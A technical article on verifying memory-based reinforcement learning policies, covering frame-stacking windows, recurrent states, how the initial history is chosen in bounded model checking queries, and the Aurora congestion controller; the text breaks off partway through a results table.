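# Encoding observation histories and recurrent memory when verifying policies that act on the past

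## Policies that act on past observations, and what a multi-step check asks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes in response, and a numerical reward scores the result. Training produces a policy, the function that chooses the next action from what the agent has observed. This function is now usually a neural network. Researchers have trained such policies to set the sending rate of Internet traffic, pick the quality of streamed video and schedule jobs in computing clusters.

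A trained network contains no readable rules to inspect, and tests reveal only the faults they happen to trigger. Formal verification aims to prove that a policy meets a stated requirement under every condition in a given range, or to find a concrete case in which it doesn't. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini observe in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that most existing methods examine a single decision by a policy without memory. But many policies have memory, because one observation often holds too little information to act on.

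### Partial observability and two kinds of memory

A photograph of a car on a road shows where the car is but not how fast it is moving. The same picture could come from a parked car or from one doing 70 kilometres an hour. If a second photograph, taken a tenth of a second later, shows the car two metres further on, its speed is about 20 metres per second. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross needs the second photograph because the decision depends on the car's speed as well as its position.

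An environment is partially observable when a single observation leaves out some part of the state that matters for choosing an action. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) gave the video game Pong as an example in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions). One screen shows the paddles and the ball but not the ball's velocity, and the best position for the paddle depends on where the ball is heading.

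The most common remedy is to give the policy a window, also called a frame stack, which combines a fixed number of the most recent observations into one input. Each new observation replaces the oldest. According to Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Sliding Windows*, four frames are enough to capture the motion of objects in Atari games, but longer delays need longer windows. Their example is a T-shaped maze in which a coloured cue at the entrance indicates the correct turn at the far junction. In a corridor of length L, the agent needs a window of L + 2 observations, so if the length is 3, an agent with a window of four has lost the cue by the time it has to turn. The window for one task in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) spans 160 observations, or 480 input numbers.

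The other remedy is a recurrent network, which keeps a vector h, its hidden state, and updates it at every step:

h' = f(h, o)

Here o is the newest observation, f is a function the network has learned, and h' replaces h. The policy then computes its action from h'. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the same arrangement in continuous time and gives the usual interpretation of h as a compressed record of the observations so far, from which the policy can estimate what it cannot observe directly. The vector h stays the same size however long the run lasts, which limits how much of the past it can hold. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) also notes this drawback.

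A window also has an update rule. If the window is (o₁, …, oₙ), oldest first, and o' arrives, the next window is (o₂, …, oₙ, o'). Memory can therefore mean either a window or a hidden state, since both update by a rule m' = f(m, o'). After n steps, a window of n observations holds none of its original contents, but a hidden state can keep a trace of its first value through the whole run.

Observation histories and recurrent memory both need an initial value, which the programmer has to choose because there is no past to record yet. The choice can vary even within one project. The frame-stacking experiments in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* fill the empty places in the window with zeros for most tasks, but use the frame from the reset for variants of the Ant Tag task.

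### A query about one decision

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) defines a verification query as a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output, where Q expresses the negation of the desired property. The solver searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds for every input that P allows. If the answer is SAT (satisfiable), the solver also returns a concrete x that violates the property. The field's annual solver competition follows the same convention, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues). Each specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

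Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. To check whether the output is always positive, they use a P that allows every input and a Q that requires an output of zero or less. The input (1, 1) produces 4 and 0 in the first hidden layer, 0 and 9 in the second, and −18 at the output. This satisfies both P and Q, so the answer is SAT and the output is not always positive.

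Each hidden neuron in that network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU suits automatic solvers well. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a neuron with output y as a choice between two linear cases: either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z. A whole ReLU network then becomes a formula of linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Bollig proves that the translation takes polynomial time and that an algorithm can always decide the resulting formula. If P and Q are also linear, the entire query keeps this form.

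Two older families of solvers handle such formulas. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches over the "or" choices and uses a procedure for linear arithmetic to rule out contradictory combinations. A mixed-integer solver represents each choice by a 0-or-1 variable and leaves the rest as linear constraints. Current tools add faster methods. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's values over the whole input range, and splits the problem into smaller cases where those bounds are too loose; for smaller networks it also uses a mixed-integer formulation, Ladner and colleagues report.

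Once every neuron has a fixed case, only a linear program remains, and that is easy to solve. The difficulty is that r neurons allow up to 2ʳ combinations of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for several closely related problems, simple enumeration takes time exponential in the number of inputs and is essentially optimal under a standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is a problem for policies with a window, since every remembered observation adds inputs.

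### From one decision to a run

Many requirements concern more than one decision. An operator may want to know that a traffic controller does not hold its sending rate down for many steps in a row while the network is idle. Each of those decisions might look harmless alone. To state the requirement one needs a model of how the policy and its environment evolve together, and the usual model is a transition system. It has four ingredients:

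- The states. A state x is a pair (s, m) of an environment state s and a memory m, where m already includes the newest observation.
- The start set I. I(x) is true if a run may begin in x.
- The transition relation T. T(x, x') is true if the system can pass from x to x' in one step: the policy picks an action from m, the environment moves from s to s' and yields an observation o', and the memory becomes m' = f(m, o').
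- The bad states B. B(x) is true if the requirement fails in x. Since the action follows from the memory, B can also rule out actions.

Eliyahu and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the state is just the network's input. Only the new observations then represent the environment, and they can take any value that the bounds and T allow. For a windowed policy such as the congestion controller Aurora, T includes a shift constraint, which requires each window to equal the previous one moved by one place, with one new observation added.

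Bounded model checking searches such a system for a violating run of limited length. For a limit of k states, it asks whether this formula has a solution:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

In words, there are states x₁ to xₖ such that the first belongs to the start set, each leads to the next, and at least one is bad. The usual routine, which *MPBMC* (2026) describes for general system designs, starts with a small k and increases it by one until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. An UNSAT result at depth k does not rule out counterexamples in longer runs, though a related method, k-induction, sometimes can.

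A network verifier takes one network, one P and one Q, so the formula has to be rewritten in that form. Eliyahu and colleagues do this by unrolling, which means placing k copies of the policy side by side and treating them as one larger network with k sets of inputs and k sets of outputs. P contains the start condition on the first set of inputs and the transition conditions between each set and the next, while Q requires that at least one of the k states be bad.

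Their toy network is again the example, now with k = 3. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1. The environment raises them by at most ½ after a positive output and lowers them by at most ½ after any other output. The requirement is that the output stays below 10. The unrolled network has six inputs and three outputs, and Q holds if any of the three outputs reaches 10. The permitted inputs of the second copy depend on the output of the first. Without such dependencies, the three copies would be unrelated decisions, and the solver could combine them into sequences that the environment could not produce.

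Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard query language, could not directly express a query over several copies of a network. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so users first had to merge the copies into a new network file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) argues that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies, and that the merged file is no longer the one deployed. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and mark them as equal.

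None of this removes the underlying computational burden. If the policy has r neurons, k copies have k·r neurons, and the worst case rises from 2ʳ combinations to 2ᵏʳ. A policy of 48 neurons, Aurora's size, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations for one decision and about 2 × 10⁷² for five. Practical solvers search far fewer combinations when their bounds settle a neuron's case without a search. They have also improved a good deal. In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit at tens of thousands of neurons, while the 2026 competition set problems on networks of up to 138 million parameters. Long runs are still hard. Marzari and colleagues point out that methods that propagate bounds through a policy and its environment lose precision as the horizon grows.

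For windowed policies, the shift constraint reduces the number of distinct observations in the query. Five copies of a policy with a window of ten have 50 places for observations, but consecutive windows overlap, so only 14 different observations can fill them. In general, k consecutive windows of length n contain n + k − 1 distinct observations instead of n·k. A query that omits the constraint is therefore less faithful and has more distinct observations.

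### Properties, and two ways for a model to be wrong

A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, for instance that a sender never raises its rate under very heavy packet loss. One bad state is enough to violate it, so the formula above encodes a search for such a state.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a sender eventually raises its rate if the network stays in excellent condition. A finite run can refute the property if it returns to an earlier state without passing through a good state, because the system could then repeat the loop forever.

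A system returns to the same state only if its memory is also the same, and a single counter in the input can make that impossible. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore also use "bounded liveness", which does not require a loop and checks only whether the system can go a set number of steps without reaching a good state.

How far each answer can be trusted depends on I and T. A model over-approximates a system if it permits everything the system can do and possibly more. UNSAT is then still trustworthy, because the model's runs include all of the system's runs and none of them contains a violation. SAT, however, may indicate a spurious violation, one that no actual run can produce. If the model instead leaves out things the system can do, UNSAT does not rule out a missed violation, which is a failure that happens in deployment but lies outside what the query covers.

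Memory makes both mistakes easy. If the car's policy reads two photographs, it has a window of two, and a query might let each photograph show the car anywhere on the road. The query then admits a window in which the car moves 200 metres in a tenth of a second. Each photograph is ordinary on its own, but no car could produce the pair, so any violation that depends on it is spurious. Hidden states have the same problem, and it is harder to spot there because nobody can tell from looking at a vector of numbers whether some real history leads to it. Marzari and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same weakness in methods that enclose hidden states in intervals.

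One could instead start every run with the zeros that the software writes to memory at a reset, but a five-step query would then cover only the first five steps after a reset. Those zeros do occur in operation, but at later steps the memory depends on observations made before the query begins. Whoever writes the query therefore has to decide which pasts to allow, by specifying what the memory may contain at step 1, and how it is related to the memory at step 2.

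## A two-frame controller worked by hand: four ways to start the history

An invented vehicle shows how much depends on that decision, and it is simple enough to check every run by hand. It drives in a straight line towards an obstacle at position 10. While it moves it covers 2 units per step, and it collides once its position p is 10 or more. Its policy has a window of two, the previous position and the current one, and estimates the speed from their difference:

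d = p(t) − p(t−1)

If p(t) + 2d is at least 10, the policy brakes and the vehicle stays at p(t) permanently. Otherwise the vehicle moves to p(t) + 2. The sum p(t) + 2d is the predicted position two steps later, so when d has its correct value of 2, the policy brakes at position 6 or above.

Nobody trained this policy, but it has the form of a very small neural network. Since p(t) + 2d equals 3p(t) − 2p(t−1), the policy compares one weighted sum of its two inputs with a threshold of 10.

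The policy takes over a vehicle that is already moving, at a position p₀ between 0 and 8. Even at 8, it can avoid the collision if it brakes at once. The first window is (q, p₀), where q is the older entry.

The state of the transition system consists of the position, the window, and a flag for whether the vehicle has stopped. The flag makes the stop permanent. Without it, a vehicle that stopped at 8 would read (8, 8) one step later, compute d = 0, and drive off again. The transition relation applies the motion rule and replaces the window (q, p) with (p, p'), where p' is the new position. A state is bad if p is 10 or more. These parts match the vehicle exactly, so any difference between the answers must come from the start set, specifically from q.

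### Four values for the missing position

At p₀ = 8, where the decision is most urgent, four ways of choosing q lead to these results:

| Start set | Previous position q | d | p₀ + 2d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable start | p₀ − 2 = 6 | 2 | 12 | Brakes, stops at 8 |
| Free start | any reading, for example 10 | −2 | 4 | Collision, spurious |
| First observation repeated | p₀ = 8 | 0 | 8 | Collision, possibly real |
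| Zero padding | 0 | 8 | 24 | Brakes, stops at 8 |

The realizable start sets the previous position to p₀ − 2, because the vehicle moves 2 units per step. At 6 or above, the policy brakes immediately. From a lower position, the vehicle advances in steps of 2, which are too short to jump over the stretch from 6 to 8, so it stops there and never passes 8. It moves at most three times (from 0 to 2, 4 and 6). A query over four states therefore covers every position it will ever take, and an UNSAT result holds for runs of any length.

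With a free start, q may be anything the position sensor can report, say from −2 to 12. The solver can then pick q = 10 and p₀ = 8. The vehicle appears to be reversing away from the obstacle, so the policy doesn't brake and the vehicle collides at 10. Any q above 7 has the same effect at p₀ = 8. No actual run has a reading of 10 followed by 8, because the vehicle has no reverse gear and would already have collided at 10. The invented reading affects only the first decision, so 8 is the only starting position at which the vehicle collides. From 7.9 it would reach 9.9, where the window holds two true positions, and the policy would brake.

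Repeating the first observation sets q to p₀. The window (8, 8) is as false a record of motion as (10, 8), since a vehicle moving 2 units per step can't be in the same place twice, but software may really write (8, 8). If the software fills the empty place by copying, and the vehicle can be in motion when the software starts, the collision will happen. If the vehicle instead always starts from rest and covers only 1 unit in its first step, it arrives at 9 with the window (8, 9), the policy computes 9 + 2 = 11, and the vehicle stops in time.

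Zero padding sets q to 0, so d equals p₀ and the policy brakes immediately if 3p₀ is at least 10. From lower positions the vehicle moves forward, its window holds two real observations one step later, and it stops between 6 and 8 as usual. The vehicle never collides, but if it starts at 4 it stays there forever, with 6 units of free road ahead. A requirement that it eventually reach position 6 would fail.

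The zeros are harmless here only because position 0 is far from the obstacle. If the sensor reported the remaining distance instead, a zero would mean "at the obstacle". A vehicle with 2 units left would then start with a history in which it had just been at the obstacle and was moving away. In positions, this is the window (10, 8), the spurious counterexample from the free start. With the distance sensor, the software would actually produce this window, so the collision would be real.

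An engineer who knows how the vehicle moves might well choose q = p₀ − 2 as the only physically consistent history. The query then returns UNSAT, but the deployed vehicle can still hit the obstacle if the software copies the first observation. The start set contained only realizable memories, but not all of them. Whether a memory is realizable depends on the whole system, including the code that fills the window.

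The free start includes (8, 8), but a solver returns one counterexample per query, and it may return (10, 8) instead. The engineer would be right to reject that window as impossible, but this would not show that the policy is safe.

### What common libraries put into a new window

Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, has a wrapper called FrameStackObservation that builds the window and fills its empty places. By default it fills them with copies of the observation from the reset, but users can choose zeros or any valid observation instead. The documentation shows all three versions for CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, with a window of three. The newest entry in each version is roughly (0.018, −0.045, −0.028, −0.032), which gives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two older entries are copies of the newest,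 four zeros each, or the custom values (1, −1, 0, 2).

Neither of the two standard choices is a possible past. The copies describe a cart that has a velocity of −0.045 but stays where it is. Four zeros describe a possible state, with the cart at rest in the centre and the pole upright, but that cart would not be at 0.018 one step later.

In Stable-Baselines3, another popular library, a reset sets the whole stack to 0 and then writes the new observation in the last place (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.stacked_observations*). The same happens whenever one episode ends and the next begins, without a separate call to the reset function, so zeros can return to the window many times while a program runs.

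A third convention appears in PyTorch's *cat_frames*, a function that builds windows from recorded runs. It repeats the first real frame by default, and can instead fill the gap with a constant, which is 0 unless the user changes it. The documentation shows four frames, (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a window of three and zeros as padding:

- First window: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1
- Second window: 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3
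- Third window: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The first frame contains a measured 0, and nothing in the input distinguishes it from the four padding 0s. A policy can tell padding from data only if the padding has a value that real observations never take, or if a separate input marks it.

With Stable-Baselines3's frame stacking, the vehicle stops in time from every starting position, but with Gymnasium's default setting, the same policy drives it into the obstacle from position 8. A query that is correct for the training software may therefore be wrong for the deployed product if a different team has rewritten the input code.

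Even the newest entry may not be a real observation. Gymnasium's DelayObservation wrapper, which imitates a slow sensor, returns zeros until the delay has passed. With a delay of two steps, the policy receives zeros at the reset and again after the first step. The first real observation arrives after the second step, when the environment has already advanced two steps. The start set for such a system must include an all-zero window paired with every environment state in which a run can begin.

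### What SAT and UNSAT prove about a given start set

A real start is a combination of environment state and memory that the deployed system can be in at the first step of the period under study. If the start set I contains every real start and the transition relation T contains every real transition, the model over-approximates the system, and an UNSAT result proves the property for runs of up to k states.

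The formula requires a chain of k states, so it covers a shorter run only if the model can extend that run to k states. For example, a four-state query detects a collision in the second state only if a third and a fourth state can follow. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999), which introduced bounded model checking, requires every state to have a successor. A model in which runs end at a collision would break this requirement and could cause the query to miss the collision.

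If I leaves out some real starts, an UNSAT result does not cover runs that begin there. The vehicle with q = p₀ − 2 is one example, and the opening example of Biere and colleagues is another. They describe a three-bit register in which every bit moves one place per step and a new bit enters at the end. This is a window of three with one-bit observations. The new bit should be 0, so that the register is empty after three shifts whatever it held before. They deliberately introduce an error by making the new bit 1, then check whether the register is empty at some point in every run. The start is free, so the register may initially hold anything. Unrolling T twice is enough to find a counterexample in which all three bits are always 1.

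A reset start would have hidden this error. If the register begins with three zeros, it is empty in the first state, which satisfies the requirement before any bit moves. The query then returns UNSAT despite the faulty wiring.

A SAT answer has the opposite weakness, because its counterexample is a real failure only if the start state and every transition are real. Eliyahu and colleagues note that an exact T guarantees a true counterexample, but that guarantee takes the start set as given. The vehicle's T is exact, yet the collision from (10, 8) is still spurious because the run begins in a state that never occurs.

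These rules suggest trying a free start first, because it requires no knowledge of how the software fills the window or how the environment behaved earlier. If the result is UNSAT, the proof covers every start, and there is no need to work out which memories are realizable. Only a SAT result requires further work. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) take the same approach in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* when they simplify a query by leaving some of the policy's inputs unconstrained. If the simplified query returns a spurious counterexample, their tool, whiRL 2.0, goes back to the original query.

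For the vehicle, a natural refinement after (10, 8) is to exclude reversing and excessive speed by requiring d to lie between 0 and 2. This smaller start set still contains both the true histories and the copied ones, so UNSAT would still be a proof for software that uses either. The query still returns SAT, because at p₀ = 8 any q above 7 and up to 8 leads to a collision. Of these windows, only (8, 8) can occur, but the solver might instead return (7.5, 8), in which the vehicle has moved half a unit in one step. To get a conclusive answer, the engineer has to list the actual cases, q = p₀ − 2 or q = p₀. Solvers support this kind of "or" constraint.

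This is easy because we can tell whether a two-position window is realizable from one subtraction and the padding code. Marzari and colleagues define a violation by a recurrent policy similarly, counting only memories that a realizable history of interaction can produce, but there is no such simple check for hidden states.

### The shift constraint, and how a window forgets its start

So far T has connected the vehicle's windows by replacing (q, p) with (p, p'). For a window of n entries, write wₜ[1] for the oldest entry at step t and wₜ[n] for the newest. The shift constraint then consists of these equations:

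wₜ₊₁[i] = wₜ[i+1] for i = 1, …, n − 1

wₜ₊₁[n] = oₜ₊₁

Here oₜ₊₁ is the new observation, and the rest of T determines which values it may take. Some windows also record the policy's past actions, and consecutive windows must then also agree on the action that led from one to the next, as Eliyahu and colleagues specify. Otherwise the solver could return a run in which the policy accelerates but its history records braking.

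Applying the first line j times gives

wₜ₊ⱼ[i] = wₜ[i+j] as long as i + j ≤ n

If i + j is greater than n, the entry in place i arrived after step t. When j = n, this is true of every place because i is at least 1, so none of the initial entries remains after n transitions. This is why the register of Biere and colleagues should be empty after three shifts. A hidden state may still depend on its initial value after n transitions.

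After n − 1 transitions, the only initial entry left is wₜ[n], now in the oldest place. It was the newest observation at the start, and in the usual case it is genuine, so the padding is gone by then, as the third window in the PyTorch example shows for n = 3. The padding can influence n − 1 decisions, which means nine for a window of ten and one for the vehicle. A delay adds to this number. If Gymnasium's wrappers delay the observations by two steps and then stack three of them, the window still contains a row of zeros after the third step and has none only after the fourth.

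A free start can still distort the result of a long query, even if one ignores the first n steps and looks for violations only in what follows. Ignoring those steps would be enough if the start could distort only the memory, but the policy also acts during them, and actions it chooses from an impossible window may take the environment to a state that no real run reaches.

The vehicle example shows this without a collision. If the vehicle starts at 7 with a previous position of 10, the policy computes d = −3 and 7 − 6 = 1, so it doesn't brake, and the vehicle moves to 9. The window is now (7, 9), with a correct difference of 2, and the policy brakes. One step later the vehicle is still at 9, and the window is (9, 9), which contains neither initial entry. From a true history, the vehicle never gets beyond 8. If the requirement were to stay below 9, this run would violate it at every step after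 the first, and the later windows would not show that an invented reading was the cause.

An UNSAT result from a free start is still a valid proof, but states like this one may keep the query from returning UNSAT, and longer runs don't remove them. To exclude them, the query has to restrict the first window or separately describe which environment states can occur.

### What happens without the shift constraint

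Suppose a query contains k copies of the policy and lets each copy's window take any value within the same bounds, with no constraint linking one window to the next. If some window w leads to a bad decision, the solver can use w for every copy and find a "run" of k bad decisions. If no such window exists, there is no bad run. The query over k steps therefore always gives the same answer as a query about one decision, although it contains k times as many neurons. A requirement about persistent behaviour, such as never making the same mistake five times in a row, becomes a requirement never to make that mistake at all.

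We can check whether the vehicle's policy alone, without the motion rule, can go k consecutive windows without braking when the position falls by 2 in each. Without the shift constraint, the solver can satisfy this query for any k by repeating the window (10, 8), even though each window after the first should begin at 8, where the previous one ended. With the shift constraint, (10, 8) must be followed by (8, 6), and then (6, 4). If readings must lie between −2 and 12, the longest such sequence runs from 12 down to −2 and contains seven windows, so a query with k = 8 returns UNSAT.

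Amir and colleagues enforce the shift constraint partly because it shrinks the search. The constraint consists of plain equations between inputs and requires no knowledge of the environment, so there is little reason to omit it.

The shift constraint still allows the solver to repeat a window whose entries are all equal. A window w can follow itself exactly when w[i] = w[i+1] for every i up to n − 1, so the constraint prevents the solver from repeating any other window. In the vehicle example, it rules out (10, 8) followed by (10, 8) but permits (8, 8) followed by (8, 8). The motion rule excludes that second sequence, because a vehicle that has not braked at 8 must be at 10 one step later. If a query has the shift constraint but leaves new observations free within their bounds, one constant history on which the policy decides badly is enough to violate a requirement over any number of steps.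 That violation is spurious unless the real environment can return the same measurements for that long while the policy keeps acting on it.

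## Aurora: a window of ten network measurements that may start with any content

The vehicle's window held two positions, and subtracting one from the other was enough to tell whether a moving vehicle could have produced them. Aurora, a policy that sets the sending rate of Internet traffic, acts on a window of 30 numbers that does not include some of the quantities needed for a similar check.

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) introduced Aurora in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues checked it over as many as ten consecutive steps. Members of the same group had already built a tool, Verily, which Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) described in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. Its queries had the same general form, but the evaluation used only the shortest possible paths and loops, which reduce to questions about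 a single decision. Multi-step work on Aurora started from the 2021 encoding. Researchers still use Aurora. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) takes it as a benchmark, and *Fair-Aurora* (2026) compares ways to make it share links fairly.

### What Aurora measures and what it decides

A sender on the Internet doesn't know the capacity of the path its packets take. If it sends too fast, packets wait in buffers and latency rises. Once a buffer is full, further packets are lost. If it sends too slowly, capacity goes unused. The sender has to judge whether its rate is too high or too low from the acknowledgements that the receiver returns.

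Aurora divides time into intervals and keeps its rate constant within each one. From the acknowledgements it computes three statistics per interval:

- The latency gradient is the speed at which latency changes. A value of 0.01 means that latency grows by 10 milliseconds per second.
- The latency ratio is the mean latency of the interval divided by the lowest mean latency of any interval since the connection began. It is never below 1.
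- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It is 1 if every packet arrives and 2 if half of them are lost.

The window holds these statistics for the last ten intervals, which makes 30 numbers. The network's only output is a number a that changes the rate. Aurora multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a if a is positive or zero, and divides it by 1 − 0.025a if a is negative. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 lowers it by about 2.4%.

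Jay and colleagues chose these statistics so that the policy would work on links unlike those it had trained on. A latency of 80 milliseconds may be excellent on one path and terrible on another, but a latency ratio of 1 is good on both. They trained Aurora on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, and it performed well on links of 1 to 128 megabits per second. But the window leaves out the sending rate, the latency in milliseconds and the link capacity, and someone would need all three to tell whether a given window could really occur.

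A window of ten intervals was not essential to Aurora's performance. Jay and colleagues trained versions with windows of one to ten intervals. The version with two eventually earned about the same reward as the version with ten, but the version with one did not within the training time they allowed. With a window of two, a verifier would have had to handle 6 inputs per decision instead of 30.

### The encoding in whiRL

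Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL, unrolls the policy and passes the resulting query to Marabou, an SMT-based solver for neural networks.

Marabou could not handle the original Aurora, built by Jay and colleagues, because its two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that does not split into linear cases. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, retrained the network, and obtained similar rewards. All their results are about this retrained version. The similar rewards are weak evidence that the results also hold for the original, because Amir and colleagues later trained several copies of Aurora to about the original's reward, and the copies failed one of the requirements under different conditions.

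In the transition relation, the shift constraint applies to each of the three statistics separately. Nine of the ten entries of each carry over to the next window, so every transition adds 27 equations. A query with k copies of the policy has 30k inputs and 27(k − 1) equations between them, which leaves

30k − 27(k − 1) = 30 + 3(k − 1)

free numbers: the 30 in the first window and three for each later interval. With k = 10, the solver chooses 57 numbers rather than 300.

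Eliyahu and colleagues add another condition that is harder to interpret. They write that the network's output in one state determines "the sending rate stored in the newest entry" of the next. But none of the 30 inputs is a sending rate. The nearest is the sending ratio, which the output alone can't determine because the ratio also depends on the previous rate and on how many packets the link delivers. Amir and colleagues' description of the same encoding suggests an answer. In their account, a state also records the network's output, which the query needs to tell good states from bad ones, and the next window gains a statistics vector "associated with" that rate change. On this reading, the output labels the transition without restricting the three new measurements, and the count of 57 is correct.

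The policy's decisions then have no effect on what it measures next. Aurora can raise its rate on an overloaded link, and the solver may still assign zero packet loss to the next interval. This is an over-approximation, so an UNSAT result remains valid. Tying the newest entry directly to the latest output could have been worse, because it could exclude real runs. Jay and colleagues allow for a delay between choosing a rate and collecting its results, so the newest entry may reflect an earlier decision.

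### Any network condition is not any thirty numbers

Eliyahu and colleagues set I(x) to true for every state, so a run may start from any state. They reason that a congestion controller should work correctly from any starting point, for instance after a route changes or another sender joins or leaves.

That demand is sensible, but it concerns the condition of the network, whereas a state in this encoding is the content of Aurora's window. If a route changes just before the query begins, the newest entry comes from the new route and the nine older ones from the old route. This combination may be unusual, but each entry is still a measurement of an actual interval, and entries from real intervals have to be consistent with each other in ways that 30 arbitrary numbers do not.

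The firmest of these couplings is between the gradient and the latency ratio, because Aurora computes both from the same packet delays. Write gⱼ and rⱼ for their values in interval j, D for the length of an interval, and M for the lowest mean latency so far. If latency changes at a steady speed within each interval and does not jump between intervals, its mean rises by (gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁) · D / 2 from one interval to the next. Dividing by M gives

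rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ = (gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁) · D / (2M)

as long as M stays the same. With intervals of 100 milliseconds, a minimum latency of 100 milliseconds and a constant gradient of 0.01, the latency ratio has to grow by 0.01 per interval. If it begins at 1.00, it stands at 1.09 in the tenth.

Because the window may start with any content, it can contain ten latency gradients of 0.01 and ten latency ratios of exactly 1. The gradients mean that latency was rising the whole time. But a ratio of 1 means that no earlier interval had a lower mean latency, so ten in a row mean that latency was level or falling. Measurement noise can cause such a mismatch in a single interval, but hardly in all ten, so a violation that depends on this kind of window is spurious.

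The solver also can't check the equation from the window, because the window doesn't contain D or M. The minimum M may date from an interval long before the oldest entry. Any ten latency ratios of at least 1 could be real on their own. If the minimum is 100 milliseconds, for example, ratios of 1.5 and 3 are latencies of 150 and 300 milliseconds. Some sets of ratios become impossible only in combination with the gradients, and how many depends on D/M. For one fixed value of D/M, the equation is linear, and a query could include it with some tolerance for noise. If D/M is unknown, the equation multiplies two variables, which many solvers don't support. Eliyahu and colleagues make a similar point about another system and advise designers to avoid inputs that depend on each other.

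The sending ratio is much less restricted. On a saturated link, it is roughly the sending rate divided by the capacity available to the sender. Whatever rates Aurora has chosen, any sequence of ratios could therefore result from some sequence of capacities. Whether that sequence of capacities is realistic depends on how fast the network's capacity can change. On a link with constant capacity, an output of 4 raises the rate by 10%, so it must raise a sending ratio of 2.0 to 2.2. On a mobile link, or with other senders coming and going, the same decision could precede almost any ratio. Even then, the ratio is a quotient of two packet counts, so it can't exceed 50 in an interval with 50 packets.

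The running minimum causes a different problem after a route change. If the old route had a latency of 50 milliseconds and the new one has 100, the latency ratio stays at 2 for the rest of the connection, even when the new route is idle. A free start includes these windows, but the requirements that Eliyahu and colleagues checked exclude them, because they all apply only when the latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01. If Aurora kept lowering its rate on the new route until almost nothing got through, none of their queries could detect it, although the free start was meant to cover route changes, among other events.

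New connections raise the same issue because they begin without ten past intervals to fill the window. If the software pads the window with zeros, the ratios of 0 lie outside the range of every requirement, so none of the results would apply to the first nine decisions after the first real measurement arrives. If it pads with gradients of 0 and ratios of 1, a new connection begins with the same window as an idle link, which lies within the range of two of the requirements.

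### Loops and repeating windows

Three of the four requirements are liveness properties, so whiRL searches for loops that contain no good state. For a windowed policy, the shift constraint determines the form these loops take.

Suppose the system alternates between two windows, w and w'. Since w' follows w, w'[i] = w[i+1]. Since w follows w', w[i] = w'[i+1], and that equals w[i+2]. Each entry is therefore the same as the one two places later, and the windows have the form

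w = x, y, x, y, x, y, x, y, x, y

w' = y, x, y, x, y, x, y, x, y, x

where x and y each stand for the three statistics of one interval. Only 6 of the 30 numbers are free. In the same way, a loop of three windows has 9 free numbers, and a loop of one window, which must contain the same entry ten times, has 3. Eliyahu and colleagues built these repeating patterns into their queries, so the search for short loops is far smaller than a search over all windows.

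The coupling between gradient and latency ratio would shrink it further. In an alternating loop, the right-hand side of the equation is the same in both directions, so the latency ratio must rise by the same amount from x to y as from y back to x, which is possible only if that amount is zero. If the minimum stays constant, the two latency ratios must then be equal and the gradients opposite, so 4 of the 6 numbers remain free. The published encoding doesn't contain this condition, so the solver may return a loop in which latency rises in every interval but ends at its starting value.

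Equal windows also do not mean that the whole system has returned to an earlier state. If Aurora outputs −1 at every step of the loop, its rate falls to about 8% of the original after 100 intervals while the window stays the same. The loop continues only if the network keeps returning the same measurements as the rate falls. This sometimes happens, and it matters for one of the counterexamples.

### Four requirements and their results

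Two of the requirements describe excellent conditions. In all ten intervals, the latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01, the latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01, and the sending ratio is exactly 1. The other two describe heavy loss on a link with a small buffer. The latency gradient and latency ratio stay within the same ranges, but every sending ratio is at least 2.

| Requirement | Conditions | What violates it | Result | Time |
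|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The rate eventually changes | Excellent | A loop in which every output is 0 | No counterexample for k up to 10 | Seconds |
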